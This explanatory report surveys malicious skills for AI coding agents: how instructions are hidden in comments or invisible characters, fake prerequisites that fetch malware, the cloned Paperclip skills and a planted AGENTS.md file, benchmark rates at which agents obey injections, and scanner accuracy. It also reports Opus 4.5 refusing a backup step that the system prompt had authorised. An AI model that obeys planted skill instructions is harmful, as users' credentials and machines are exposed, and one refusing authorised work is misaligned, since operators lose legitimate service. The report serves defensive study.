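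VirusTotal describes some skills that told the agent not to report what it was doing, but gives no count. Legitimate skills also use words like "silently", and simple rules couldn't distinguish them from malicious ones.

### Undoing the concealment

Defenders counter obfuscation by normalising a file, which means converting it to a standard, readable form before judging it. VirusTotal recommends removing zero-width characters, decoding or rejecting tag characters, and shortening long runs of blank lines. The cleaned text then goes to the rules or the model. A scanner can also decode a Base64 string and inspect the result. The result may contain another encoded string, so one pass isn't always enough.

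Deleting invisible characters lets a rule match words that someone had split up, but it also destroys the evidence of the splitting, so a scanner should record what it removed and where. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would damage some emoji and text in Indic scripts, which use them legitimately. This damage matters most in the copy that the agent will use. A scanner can remove all of these characters from its own working copy, since nobody needs to read that copy.

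However, cleaning only the scanner's copy leaves the original text for the agent. Wang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same text, either by showing reviewers what the model will receive or by stripping hidden content before it reaches the model. Stripping comments from SKILL.md should do little harm, because they are normally notes for human editors. For zero-width characters, Graves suggests a filter that targets only the patterns used for encoding.

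After normalisation reveals the text, a reviewer still has to decide whether it is malicious. Harmless software often encodes data too. Web pages embed small images in Base64, email programs use it for attachments, and developers compress code to make it load faster. Rehberger's scan of two large skill collections found invisible characters but no evident attack. VirusTotal's counts show how many malicious skills hide instructions, but not what share of skills with comments or invisible characters are malicious. The 28 skills that used an HTML comment maliciously are therefore not enough to calculate the precision of a rule that flags every skill containing one, which would probably be very low.

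The decoded content is much better evidence. A string that decodes to a logo is harmless, but one that decodes to an instruction to copy the user's passwords is not, regardless of the skill's description. Many strings will decode to something in between, such as a command that downloads an update. The reviewer then has to check whether the advertised task needs that command and trace where the decoded data goes, since the same bytes may be harmless in an image viewer but dangerous in a program that executes them.

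## How common are such attacks outside the laboratory?

In two scans that each covered more than 60,000 published skills, researchers confirmed fewer than 1% as malicious. The share was much higher on ClawHub around the start of February 2026, when the marketplace was small and a few accounts were uploading malware in bulk. These figures don't separate attacks that combine channels from other malicious skills. But most of the malicious skills in one large collection use a fake prerequisite, which needs both a persuasive instruction and an outside program.

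### The main counts

ClawHub opened in January 2026 and had fewer than 2,000 skills that month, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* lists 28 malicious skills from 27–29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools, and all relied on the same attacker-controlled server.

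The security company Koi found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub at about the same time. It linked 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc (Underhill, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, 2026). Another security company, Antiy, gives a much larger figure of at least 1,184 in *ClawHavoc*. Guo et al. and Tencent both treat this as the size of the campaign, but Antiy describes it as the number of malicious skills that had ever appeared on ClawHub.

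| Who counted | Skills examined | Date of the sample | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Around 1 February 2026 | 341 | 12% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | 3,984, almost all on ClawHub | 3 February 2026 | 76, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Antiy | ClawHub, including removed skills | All time, up to its report | At least 1,184 | Not known |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | January 2026 | 157, after sandbox tests and review | 0.16% |
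| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub | 20 April 2026 | 627, after sandbox tests and review | 0.95% |

Liu, Chen and colleagues studied skills from two sites that index them from public GitHub repositories. Software picked out 4,287 skills with suspicious patterns in their code or instructions. When the team ran these in a sandbox, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed each of those by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs. The sites' maintainers later removed all 157 malicious skills.

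The researchers call the 157 a lower bound. They re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 1.9% were attacks the sandbox had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 more attacks, and the malicious share of all skills would rise only to 0.24%. But 93.2% of the 413 contained dormant triggers, code that waits for a condition that didn't arise during the one-minute test. The paper doesn't establish how many of those skills were malicious. If nearly all such skills among the 4,130 were, the share would be about 4%. The researchers also classed the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as probably harmless, without running them.

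Zhao and colleagues likewise started with a scanner. It flagged 2,473 skills, about four for each one that the team went on to confirm.

### Why the figures differ

Estimates differ partly because studies count different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one security issue in 1,467 of the 3,984 skills they examined (37%) and a critical one in 534 (13%), but confirmed only 76 as malicious. Many of the issues are weaknesses in benign skills. For example, 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched third-party content, which could carry an injection even if the skill's author meant no harm. Other skills contained an API key that the developer had apparently left in by accident. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, about 160 times the share they confirmed as malicious in their own study.

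Snyk's count of 76 is also too low, because its team reviewed only some of the flagged skills. That probably explains much of the gap between its figure and the 341 that Koi counted in the same marketplace in the same week.

The count also depends partly on how "malicious" is defined. Snyk's 76 include moltbookagent, a skill that the team describes as having "no malicious action per se". It inserts odd Unicode text into everything the agent writes and tries to persuade the agent to ignore its safety rules. A study that counted only skills that steal data or make unauthorised connections might well have left it out.

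The marketplace was also growing very fast. Zhao and colleagues cite later reports that Koi's count had passed 824 by the time ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, or about 8% of the total. By 20 April, ClawHub had 66,157 skills. Between Koi's first count and that date, the number of known malicious skills nearly doubled, while their share fell from 12% to under 1%. The share fell mostly because so many new skills were added, so the decline is not evidence that attackers had given up. The same caution applies to an estimate by the security company Bitdefender, cited by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.

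Removals distort the figures in the other direction. When Zhao and colleagues checked ClawHub again on 15 July, they could identify only 23 of their 627 malicious skills. The marketplace labelled 19 of those as malicious and four as suspicious. A fresh sample that day would have missed the other 604, however good the scanner was. Antiy avoided this problem by including removed skills in its count of 1,184, but that count therefore has no matching total. Dividing it by the 3,498 skills left on ClawHub after the removals would give a meaningless 34%.

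Removal can also be slow. Antiy attributed 677 malicious packages to an account called hightower6eu when ClawHub had 3,498 skills, probably in early February. Zhao and colleagues still found 354 malicious skills from the same account in their April collection. Either ClawHub had left about half of the 677 packages in place for more than two months, or the attacker had uploaded more.

In VirusTotal's October figures, 6,637 of 35,878 skills (18.5%) were malicious, a higher share than in the other recent count. The sample contains only skills that people submitted, and people are more likely to submit skills they already suspect, so the figure can't be used to estimate the share of malicious skills in a marketplace.

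Adding the counts would also be wrong because they overlap heavily. Several teams studied ClawHub within a few months of each other and found skills by the same publishers.

### A few prolific publishers

Two accounts published 552 (88%) of the 627 skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as malicious. hightower6eu published 354 and sakaen736jih published 198. A third account, zaycv, published 20. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had already noticed zaycv in February, when they found more than 40 skills that followed one pattern and seemed to have been generated by a program. Without the two largest publishers, the April scan would have found 75 malicious skills, or about one in 900.

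Similarly, a single publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on the GitHub-based sites. It used one template to impersonate brands from 15 industries, including finance and healthcare.

Guo and colleagues traced 569 of their 703 real malicious skills (81%) to two of the 50 accounts in the collection. They don't name the two accounts, which are probably the pair that dominate the April scan. Their method favoured prolific attackers. They began with skills that security companies had already exposed, looked for other uploads by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from the history of code repositories. Their sample therefore can't show what share of all malicious skills the two accounts produced. The April scan is better evidence for that because it covered the whole marketplace.

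Even a full scan may exaggerate the concentration. Once a researcher recognises one copy of a template, the others are easy to find, but a single unusual attack is more likely to go unnoticed.

Most of the 703 skills (607, or 86.3%) also used the same tactic, a fake prerequisite. About a third (247 skills) targeted cryptocurrency, for instance by looking for wallets or the phrases that unlock them, and 78% of those came from one account. A scanner can therefore score well on this collection by recognising one campaign.

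Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) target the agent itself. Five redirect its goals, three override its other instructions, two change its role, one tries to bypass its safety rules and one manipulates the content of its answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found broadly similar attacks in 16 of their 157 skills (10%), where the attacker tried to override the agent's instructions without also having it download and run an outside script. The true share is unclear because the two teams used different marketplaces and definitions, but attackers in both samples mostly wanted credentials or a foothold on the user's computer.

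In Snyk's study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues detected prompt injection in 91% of their 76 malicious skills, while Guo and colleagues describe it as nearly absent from theirs. The results differ largely because Guo's team assigned each skill only one attack vector, whereas several of Snyk's checks could match the same skill. Snyk's overlapping matches are more informative about multi-channel attacks. Its check for malicious code matched all 76 skills, which suggests that most of the attackers behind them used text and code together.

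### The cloned Paperclip skills

Marketplace counts measure what attackers published, not how many people ran it. A campaign from the summer of 2026 illustrates how hard it is to find out how many did.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who impersonated Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July the attacker registered a web address one letter away from a plausible one and published a full copy of Paperclip's code, including its skills. Three days later the copied skills were on skills.sh, a marketplace owned by the cloud company Vercel. They were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

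On 11 July the attacker added a malicious set-up guide to the skills. It contained instructions to download and run a program that searched as many as 127 places on the computer for login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the guide only if the agent had to install or start Paperclip. Some skills didn't mention the guide but referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred it to the guide. A reviewer who opened one of these skills would have found no harmful command, and the program that stole the data was on the attacker's server.

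The skills kept their names, install counts and place in the rankings when their content changed. This is the rug pull that Invariant Labs described for tools in 2025, applied to a whole marketplace listing.

The attacker also published two packages containing similar malware on PyPI. Researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious and appeared on the marketplace's trending list during that time. Zenity Labs noticed them late on 1 August, and Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from the researchers. This is only one attacker's experience, but it is consistent with defenders watching software packages far more closely than skills.

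By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family of skills. The marketplace counts repeat installs, and the total adds up several skills that people may have installed as a set, so it doesn't measure the number of users, let alone victims. On 11 July the site showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six, almost exactly six times as many. Individual skills later reached nearly 300,000 each. The 1.7 million may well represent about 300,000 installs of one bundle, by an unknown number of people or automated systems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had also warned in February that attackers can inflate download figures.

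Some of those installs date from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Later installs included the malicious guide, but the malware ran only if the agent acted on the guide or ran the attacker's version of Paperclip. Zenity Labs advises defenders to treat a computer as compromised if the malware ran, and to treat an installation alone as an exposure to investigate. Its researchers saw the malware collect credentials in their own isolated tests, but they do not know how many real users it reached.

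Zenity Labs could not give a number of victims. TechRadar acknowledges this in its article, despite the headline *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The article also reports that the researchers found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills. Anyone who installed one must delete it by hand, because removing a listing from the marketplace leaves existing copies in place.

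### A planted file in a Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reports an October 2026 incident that involved no marketplace. A coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install function-color, a package already known to be malicious, but Forever's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. The company's researchers traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes.

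Agents follow the instructions in such files because a project's developers normally write them. But anyone who runs a web page can put one in a visitor's Downloads folder, because the page can save a file there, with any name and contents, without the user clicking anything. Operating systems stop downloaded programs from running without approval, but they don't apply this check to text files, which were harmless until agents began to follow instructions in them.

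Forever's researchers tested the idea with a web page that delivered the customer's file to an isolated machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, followed the file's instructions and ran the real malicious package. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), a German account of the case, explains that in September Claude Code had begun to read AGENTS.md files in folders that contained no CLAUDE.md.

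The experiment shows that a website could have planted the file, but not that one did, although the subtitle of Forever's article presents this as what attackers are doing. Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. It could also have arrived in an archive or an email attachment.

Forever Security adds that about half of its customers run a coding agent in a Downloads folder, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. KIberblick points out that the company sells monitoring for AI agents and produced these figures itself. The customers are presumably companies, so one employee running an agent in a Downloads folder might be enough for a whole firm to count towards the first figure. Neither figure measures how often attackers plant such files. The known case involves one file on one computer, and Forever recognised the attack because the package was already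 notorious. The same file with an unknown package might have gone unnoticed, so it is difficult to say whether such cases are rare or this was just the first one caught.

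## How often do agents carry out the planted instructions?

In two 2026 benchmarks of poisoned skills, between 9% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending largely on the model. Newer models do far better on AI companies' own prompt-injection tests, but the published figures mostly cover browsers, screens and coding tools. Those results may not carry over to skills, because a model can learn to distrust instructions on a web page but is supposed to follow the ones in a skill.

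### Injections in a skill's text

Skill-Inject uses 23 skills for jobs such as editing documents and taking payments. Schmotz and colleagues paired each injection with an ordinary user request, which gave 202 combinations, and ran the agent in an isolated container. A separate language model then checked the agent's output, files and command log to determine whether the agent had finished the user's task and whether it had carried out the injection.

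The results below are for eight models, each in its own company's coding program. "Contextual" injections are those that may or may not be harmful, like the presentation backup. The warning is a rule in the system prompt that forbids the action.

| Model | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, with warning | Always harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 56.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 25.9% | 42.7% |
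| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 45.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 6.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 2.9% | 8.5% |

The paper gives the contextual rate without a policy as 41–79% in its text but 8.6–67.6% in its full results table. The table is probably more reliable, since it breaks the results down by model and policy.

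The first column may count some acceptable behavior as failure, because an agent that makes an unexplained backup may be doing what the user's employer wants. The second column is stricter. The warning cut the rate by about three-quarters for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 but hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose slightly, from 37.4% to 41.0%. Some of the warnings also left the agent to work out whether they applied. The one for the backup example forbids transfers to "unapproved destinations" without naming the server, which the skill calls "our central server".

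An agent can also have a low attack rate because it carries out fewer instructions of any kind. Haiku 4.5 completed 65% of the user's tasks in the condition without a policy, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Schmotz and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low attack rate to the length of the skill files, many of which were too long for its context, so it missed the injection along with the legitimate instructions.

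When the researchers moved the payload from SKILL.md to a second channel, a separate script, the attack's success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual injections and from 53.7% to 62.8% for always-harmful ones. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it.

They also tried adding a sentence to the skill's description, which the agent loads at start-up. Averaged over three models, a warning alone reduced the attack success rate from 46.8% to 26.1%, but adding the sentence raised it back to 43.7% despite the warning.

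### Attacks that use the files around a skill

In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a full multi-channel attack. Their 155 cases, based on 47 ordinary tasks, often combine misleading skill instructions with other files the agent relies on, such as helper scripts, configuration, stored memories or reference documents. The user's request is always harmless. A small program written for each case then looks for evidence of the unsafe behaviour in the files and records the agent leaves behind.

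Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Code with Opus 4.6 (15.5%) and most often against OpenAI's Codex program with the Chinese model GLM-5.1 (50.3%). Codex with GPT-5.5 completed the most user tasks of any combination (42.6%), but 41.8% of the attacks against it succeeded. For Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate was 48.4%.

The program running the model can also affect the rate, though not for every model. GLM-5.1's rate was 50.3% in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.7's was almost the same in both (33.5% and 34.2%). A model's rate in one program is therefore at best a rough guide to its rate in another.

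The researchers tested how much the supporting files contributed by removing them from a subset of 60 cases, leaving only the part of the attack that the skill's text could express. Success fell sharply where the attack needed the files to work, and much less where the files only carried the payload or made the instructions more convincing. Removing one channel will therefore stop some multi-channel attacks but only weaken others.

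The attacks also interfered with the assigned tasks. On the same 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of the tasks with clean files and 31.7% under attack. An unfinished task might alert the user that something had gone wrong, but some attacks succeeded in runs that completed the whole task.

These scores depend on small checking programs that may miss things. Two language models reviewed all the cases. One rated the checker as looking for the right evidence in 87.1% of them, and the other in 95.5%. Three human experts also reviewed every case, and the team revised those that scored badly.

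Both benchmarks mostly measure what happens during a single task. *SkillHarm*, which tracks poisoned skills through each stage of their use, reports attack success rates of up to 86.3%.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in it. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That could matter for skills, because an agent that accepts a skill as legitimate may treat its contents much like a request.

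The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Some of the protection in browsers comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A developer who builds an agent on the same model without those safeguards shouldn't expect the lower rate. With the safeguards on and extended reasoning off, Opus 4.8 also had an attack success rate of zero across 129 environments, so Opus 5's zero is a smaller improvement than it seems.

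Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the June system card, gives attack success rates for coding agents of 0.41% with Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% with Opus 4.8. The attackers adapted their attempts to the model.

Attacks on earlier models succeeded more often when the attacker could keep trying. In February, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attack in a coding environment.

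The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for Opus 4.5 as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or about 38%, after ten attempts and more than 99% after a hundred. The measured 63% is well below that, which suggests that the model resists some attacks almost completely and others unreliably.

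OpenAI's results are harder to compare. Its card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 seldom succeeded when they came directly through the chat, but succeeded more often when they came through tools and external content.

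It isn't clear how much of this progress carries over to skills, because both skill benchmarks predate Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Opus 4.5 appears in both kinds of test. In Gray Swan's general test, 4.7% of single attempts against it succeeded, while in Skill-Inject it carried out 26.6% of the contextual injections. The tests differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of skills alone, but a low score on a general prompt-injection test doesn't guarantee a low score on a skill benchmark.

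### What counts as a verified attack

MalSkillBench also reports how often its attacks "worked", but its figures come from checking that its samples were malicious, not from measuring how often agents carry out planted instructions. Guo and colleagues needed malicious samples for all 108 combinations of vector, behaviour and placement. To check each sample, they installed it in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, inside a sandbox, and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. Each run could last up to six minutes.

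Monitoring software recorded system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. For attacks involving code, one check compared this record with signs the team had listed in advance, such as a connection to a particular address. In a second check, GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred. A sample passed if either check confirmed at least one behaviour, but the model's confirmation counted only if its confidence was 0.7 or more.

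Of 3,757 samples, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for code injection, 91.9% for mixed attacks and 75.8% for prompt injection. Among prompt injections, 89.7% passed when the text fitted the purpose of the whole document, 74.3% when it was a few sentences in an otherwise genuine skill, and 62.5% when it was concealed, for example in comments or invisible characters.

The judging model sorted prompt injections into those that changed the agent's behaviour as intended, those that the agent noticed and refused, and those that had no effect. Because the first two groups both counted as verified, an agent that refused every injection would have produced a rate of 100%. These rates therefore don't measure how often attacks succeeded.

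This makes sense for a collection meant to test scanners, since a refusal is evidence that the skill contains something objectionable. But the 75.8% doesn't measure how often agents obeyed. In the remaining 24.2% of cases, the agent carried on as normal. With concealed text, this happened 37.5% of the time, perhaps because the agent couldn't decode the text or ignored it.

The evidence for prompt injections is also weaker because the team judged them from what the agent wrote, even when the injection called for an action such as sending a file. Two researchers later reviewed 300 verified samples, 100 for each vector, and agreed with every label. This supports the claim that the skills are malicious, but the rates still don't measure how often agents follow the planted instructions.

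Refusals did not count toward the 91.9% for mixed attacks, so that figure is closer to a success rate. It suggests that splitting an attack between instructions and code makes it only slightly less reliable, at least in OpenCode. But the team revised failed samples and retried them up to three times, so an attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

### What a refusal is worth

A model's own refusal has some advantages over a scanner. The model has access to the user's request, needs no extra software, and can tell the user what it found. In one Skill-Inject run, Opus 4.5 set up a code repository as requested but declined to run the skill's set-up script, which would have linked the repository to an outside address. It explained this in its final summary, so a user who read the summary would know to remove the skill.

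Opus 4.5 was wrong to refuse in that run. The system prompt contained a policy authorising the action, but the model treated the policy as part of the attack. An organisation that relied on this kind of refusal would have trouble running its own backups. Across all the contextual injections, Opus 4.5 carried out 1.4% when a policy authorised them and 26.6% when there was no policy. Schmotz and colleagues suspect that authorising the action made the model more likely to treat it as an attack.

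Models are also better at spotting an injection when asked to look for one. When asked to review skills, Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean ones and 4.4% of those with an injection, but it carried out 15.9% of the always-harmful injections while working on a task. The two experiments used somewhat different sets, but the difference is a good reason to have a separate review before the agent starts work, when it isn't yet expected to follow the skill.

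A model can't refuse planted instructions it hasn't read, and an agent can run a bundled script without opening it. This probably explains much of the higher success rate of scripts in Skill-Inject.

Even a model that rarely obeys planted instructions can be worth attacking. If an agent obeys 1% of the time, a skill that 10,000 people run once each would still produce about 100 victims. Attackers can also improve their odds by testing different versions of an injection beforehand. Schmotz and colleagues placed each always-harmful injection at five different positions in the skill file and counted a success if any of the five worked. GPT-5.2's rate was 38.9%, compared with 18.3% for single runs, though the two figures come from different subsets and judges. The rates for Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 hardly changed.

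### Steps that look like part of the task

An open override, such as "ignore your previous instructions", conflicts with what the user asked for, and developers have had years to train models against the phrase. A backup step creates no such conflict, and the agent can't tell from the skill whether the user's organisation approved the server. Refusing every such step would also break many legitimate skills.

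The measurements only partly support this argument. In Skill-Inject, six of the eight models carried out contextual injections more often than always-harmful ones, though the two rates were almost equal for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out the always-harmful ones more often. The comparison is an imperfect test because the always-harmful injections are also disguised. For example, one is a database "integrity check" whose last step deletes the databases.

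Jin and colleagues found that agents fell for an average of 58.7% of attacks that relied on misleading context, such as poisoned examples or references, and 19.2% of those that tampered with the programs that run the agent's code. They suggest that agents are more cautious about changes to running software than about advice that looks relevant to the task. The less frequent failure can be more serious, because running a compromised program can expose the whole computer, while trusting a poisoned reference may spoil a document.

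MalSkillBench verified 63.3% of instruction overrides, the lowest rate of any behaviour, and 88.2% of prompt injections that asked for concrete actions such as stealing files. So more than a third of the overrides had no visible effect. Because refusals count as verified, the figures don't show whether the agents obeyed the concrete requests more often or only refused them more often.

Giving the agent clearer rules helps to some extent. When Jin and colleagues added trusted instruction files to Codex that told it how to treat untrusted material, attacks succeeded less often, but the agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks. An agent could instead ask the user about each doubtful step, but that depends on users reading the questions. In the original PowerPoint demonstration, the upload ran under a "don't ask again" approval that the user had already given for something else.

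## How well do existing scanners detect malicious skills?

Agents carry out planted instructions often enough that marketplaces and companies try to catch malicious skills before anyone installs them. Some current scanners catch nearly all malicious skills and others flag few harmless ones, but none does both well. In tests on MalSkillBench, the most sensitive scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless ones. The scanner with the fewest false alarms missed nearly four out of five malicious skills.

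### The main results

Guo and colleagues ran twelve scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Some scanners apply only fixed rules, while others also use a language model. VirusTotal passes the files to dozens of antivirus engines. The table lists eight of the twelve configurations.

| Scanner | Recall | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
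| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 64 | 937 | 88.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 287 | 1,465 | 80.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 527 | 620 | 85.6% |
| SkillScan-Security, rules only | 84.0% | 631 | 2,542 | 67.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 2,541 | 384 | 49.0% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2,814 | 82 | 43.8% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | 28.7% | 2,814 | 548 | 40.2% |
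| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 3,093 | 4 | 35.5% |

Adding a language model raised Cisco's recall from 35.6% to 92.7% and nearly quadrupled its false alarms. Sentry gained even more recall from its model, with a smaller increase in false alarms. But Sentry ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Cisco and AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-5.4-mini, so the results don't show whether Sentry has a better design or just a better model for this job.

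Scanners mostly raise false alarms because harmless skills, like malicious ones, install helper programs, run commands and ask for access tokens. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* examined 2,790 findings that had led scanners to reject harmless skills, and 36% of them concerned access to credentials, settings or other local data. One of the rejected skills makes phone calls on the user's behalf. It was flagged for sending its API key to the phone-call service that had issued the key, which it has to do to log in.

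F1 is a poor guide to these results. Half of the test set is malicious, so a program that flagged every skill would score about 66%, higher than eight of the twelve configurations. VirusTotal is one of those eight, yet its alarms are far more useful than those of a program that flags everything. Skill Security Scan, a rule-based tool, did perform worse than chance on this test set, flagging 21.5% of the harmless skills and 8.7% of the malicious ones.

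### Recall by attack vector

The scanners that use a language model caught almost all the attacks that involved code. Most of their misses were prompt injections.

| Scanner | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

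In Guo and colleagues' tests, Sentry's recall was 97.6% on prompt injection and above 91% for each of the fifteen behaviours. The other scanners' recall dropped on prompt injection and on attacks against the agent itself. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on these attacks.

Splitting an attack between instructions and code did not make it harder to detect for scanners that read both. Even Cisco's fixed rules did better on mixed attacks than on pure code injection. Most mixed attacks in the benchmark include a step that fetches something for a script to use, and a rule can match that step. Cisco's rules caught 77.3% of the attacks in which the agent downloaded a file for a script to run. These results cover only the three kinds of mixed attack that the researchers generated, and may not hold for attacks such as the PowerPoint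 skill with the backup script, which downloads nothing.

These percentages also seem to leave out the real attacks. AI-Infra-Guard's rates imply about 344 misses among the generated skills, and it missed about 183 of the 703 real ones, which adds up to its total of 527 in the first table. So its 99.2% on code injection doesn't hold for the attacks people actually published, even though the researchers labelled most of them as code injection.

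Content manipulation, in which a skill inserts biased or false material into the agent's answers, was the hardest behaviour for two of the scanners to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these attacks, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. A skill for writing reports normally tells the agent what to emphasise, so the scanner has to determine whether an instruction serves the user.

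Scanners often detect a problem but still let the skill through. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* tested AI-Infra-Guard and counted 412 misses. In 324 of them, the scanner found the payload or something related to it, then dropped the finding during review. For example, it detected that a financial-analysis skill told the agent to bias company valuations, but classified this as a compliance issue rather than a security threat. Whether that counts as a miss depends partly on what a security scanner is meant to catch.

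In another case, skill-vetter, a skill that guides an agent through reviewing other skills, identified the hook in project-init that makes every later Claude Code session fetch and run an attacker's code. It advised the user to remove the hook or check the remote code, but didn't reject the skill. A user who followed this advice would have been safe, but a marketplace that acts only on the final verdict would have published project-init.

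### Package scanners and prompt-injection filters

Many organisations already scan npm or PyPI packages for malicious code, and some filter for prompt injection. Guo and colleagues tested five package scanners and six prompt-injection filters on the same skills, and none of the eleven was usable.

Microsoft's OSSGadget, which analyses packages, caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Datadog's GuardDog flagged only 49 harmless skills but caught just 15.4% of the malicious ones. Among the filters, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails caught 96.0% with 3,478 false alarms, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 12.9% with six. Attention Tracker, an academic method that looks for signs of injection in a model's attention patterns, flagged every skill in the test. Bandit4Mal, a package scanner, was the least bad compromise, catching 36.2% of the malicious skills with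 242 false alarms.

Package scanners and prompt-injection filters each cover only half of a skill, either its code or its instructions. A package scanner looks for dangerous functions, suspicious dependencies and known patterns in code, so it misses a sentence that tells the agent to upload a customer's file. A prompt-injection filter looks for text meant to take control of a model. Since every SKILL.md contains instructions to an agent, a sensitive filter flags nearly every skill. A less sensitive filter flags only the language of a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model break its rules), so it can miss a fake prerequisite, which doesn't need such language to work.

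The researchers gave the filters both SKILL.md and the scripts, joined into one long text, but the filters can interpret only the SKILL.md half. The researchers suggest that this code-heavy input caused some of the false alarms. A company might get somewhat better results by running a filter on SKILL.md alone, but the filter still couldn't judge what a script does.

### Combining two verdicts

The researchers then paired each package scanner with each filter and tried two rules. The first flags a skill if either tool does, so it catches more attacks but also produces both tools' false alarms. With this rule, OSSGadget and NeMo Guardrails together caught 99.2% of the malicious skills but also flagged 96.4% of the harmless ones.

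Requiring both tools to agree reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. Some pairs of tools that rarely flag anything produced no false alarms, but they caught only 2.8–5.0% of attacks. Recall stayed high only when both tools flag almost everything. OSSGadget or a similarly sensitive package scanner, paired with NeMo Guardrails, still caught 94–96% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 80–84%.

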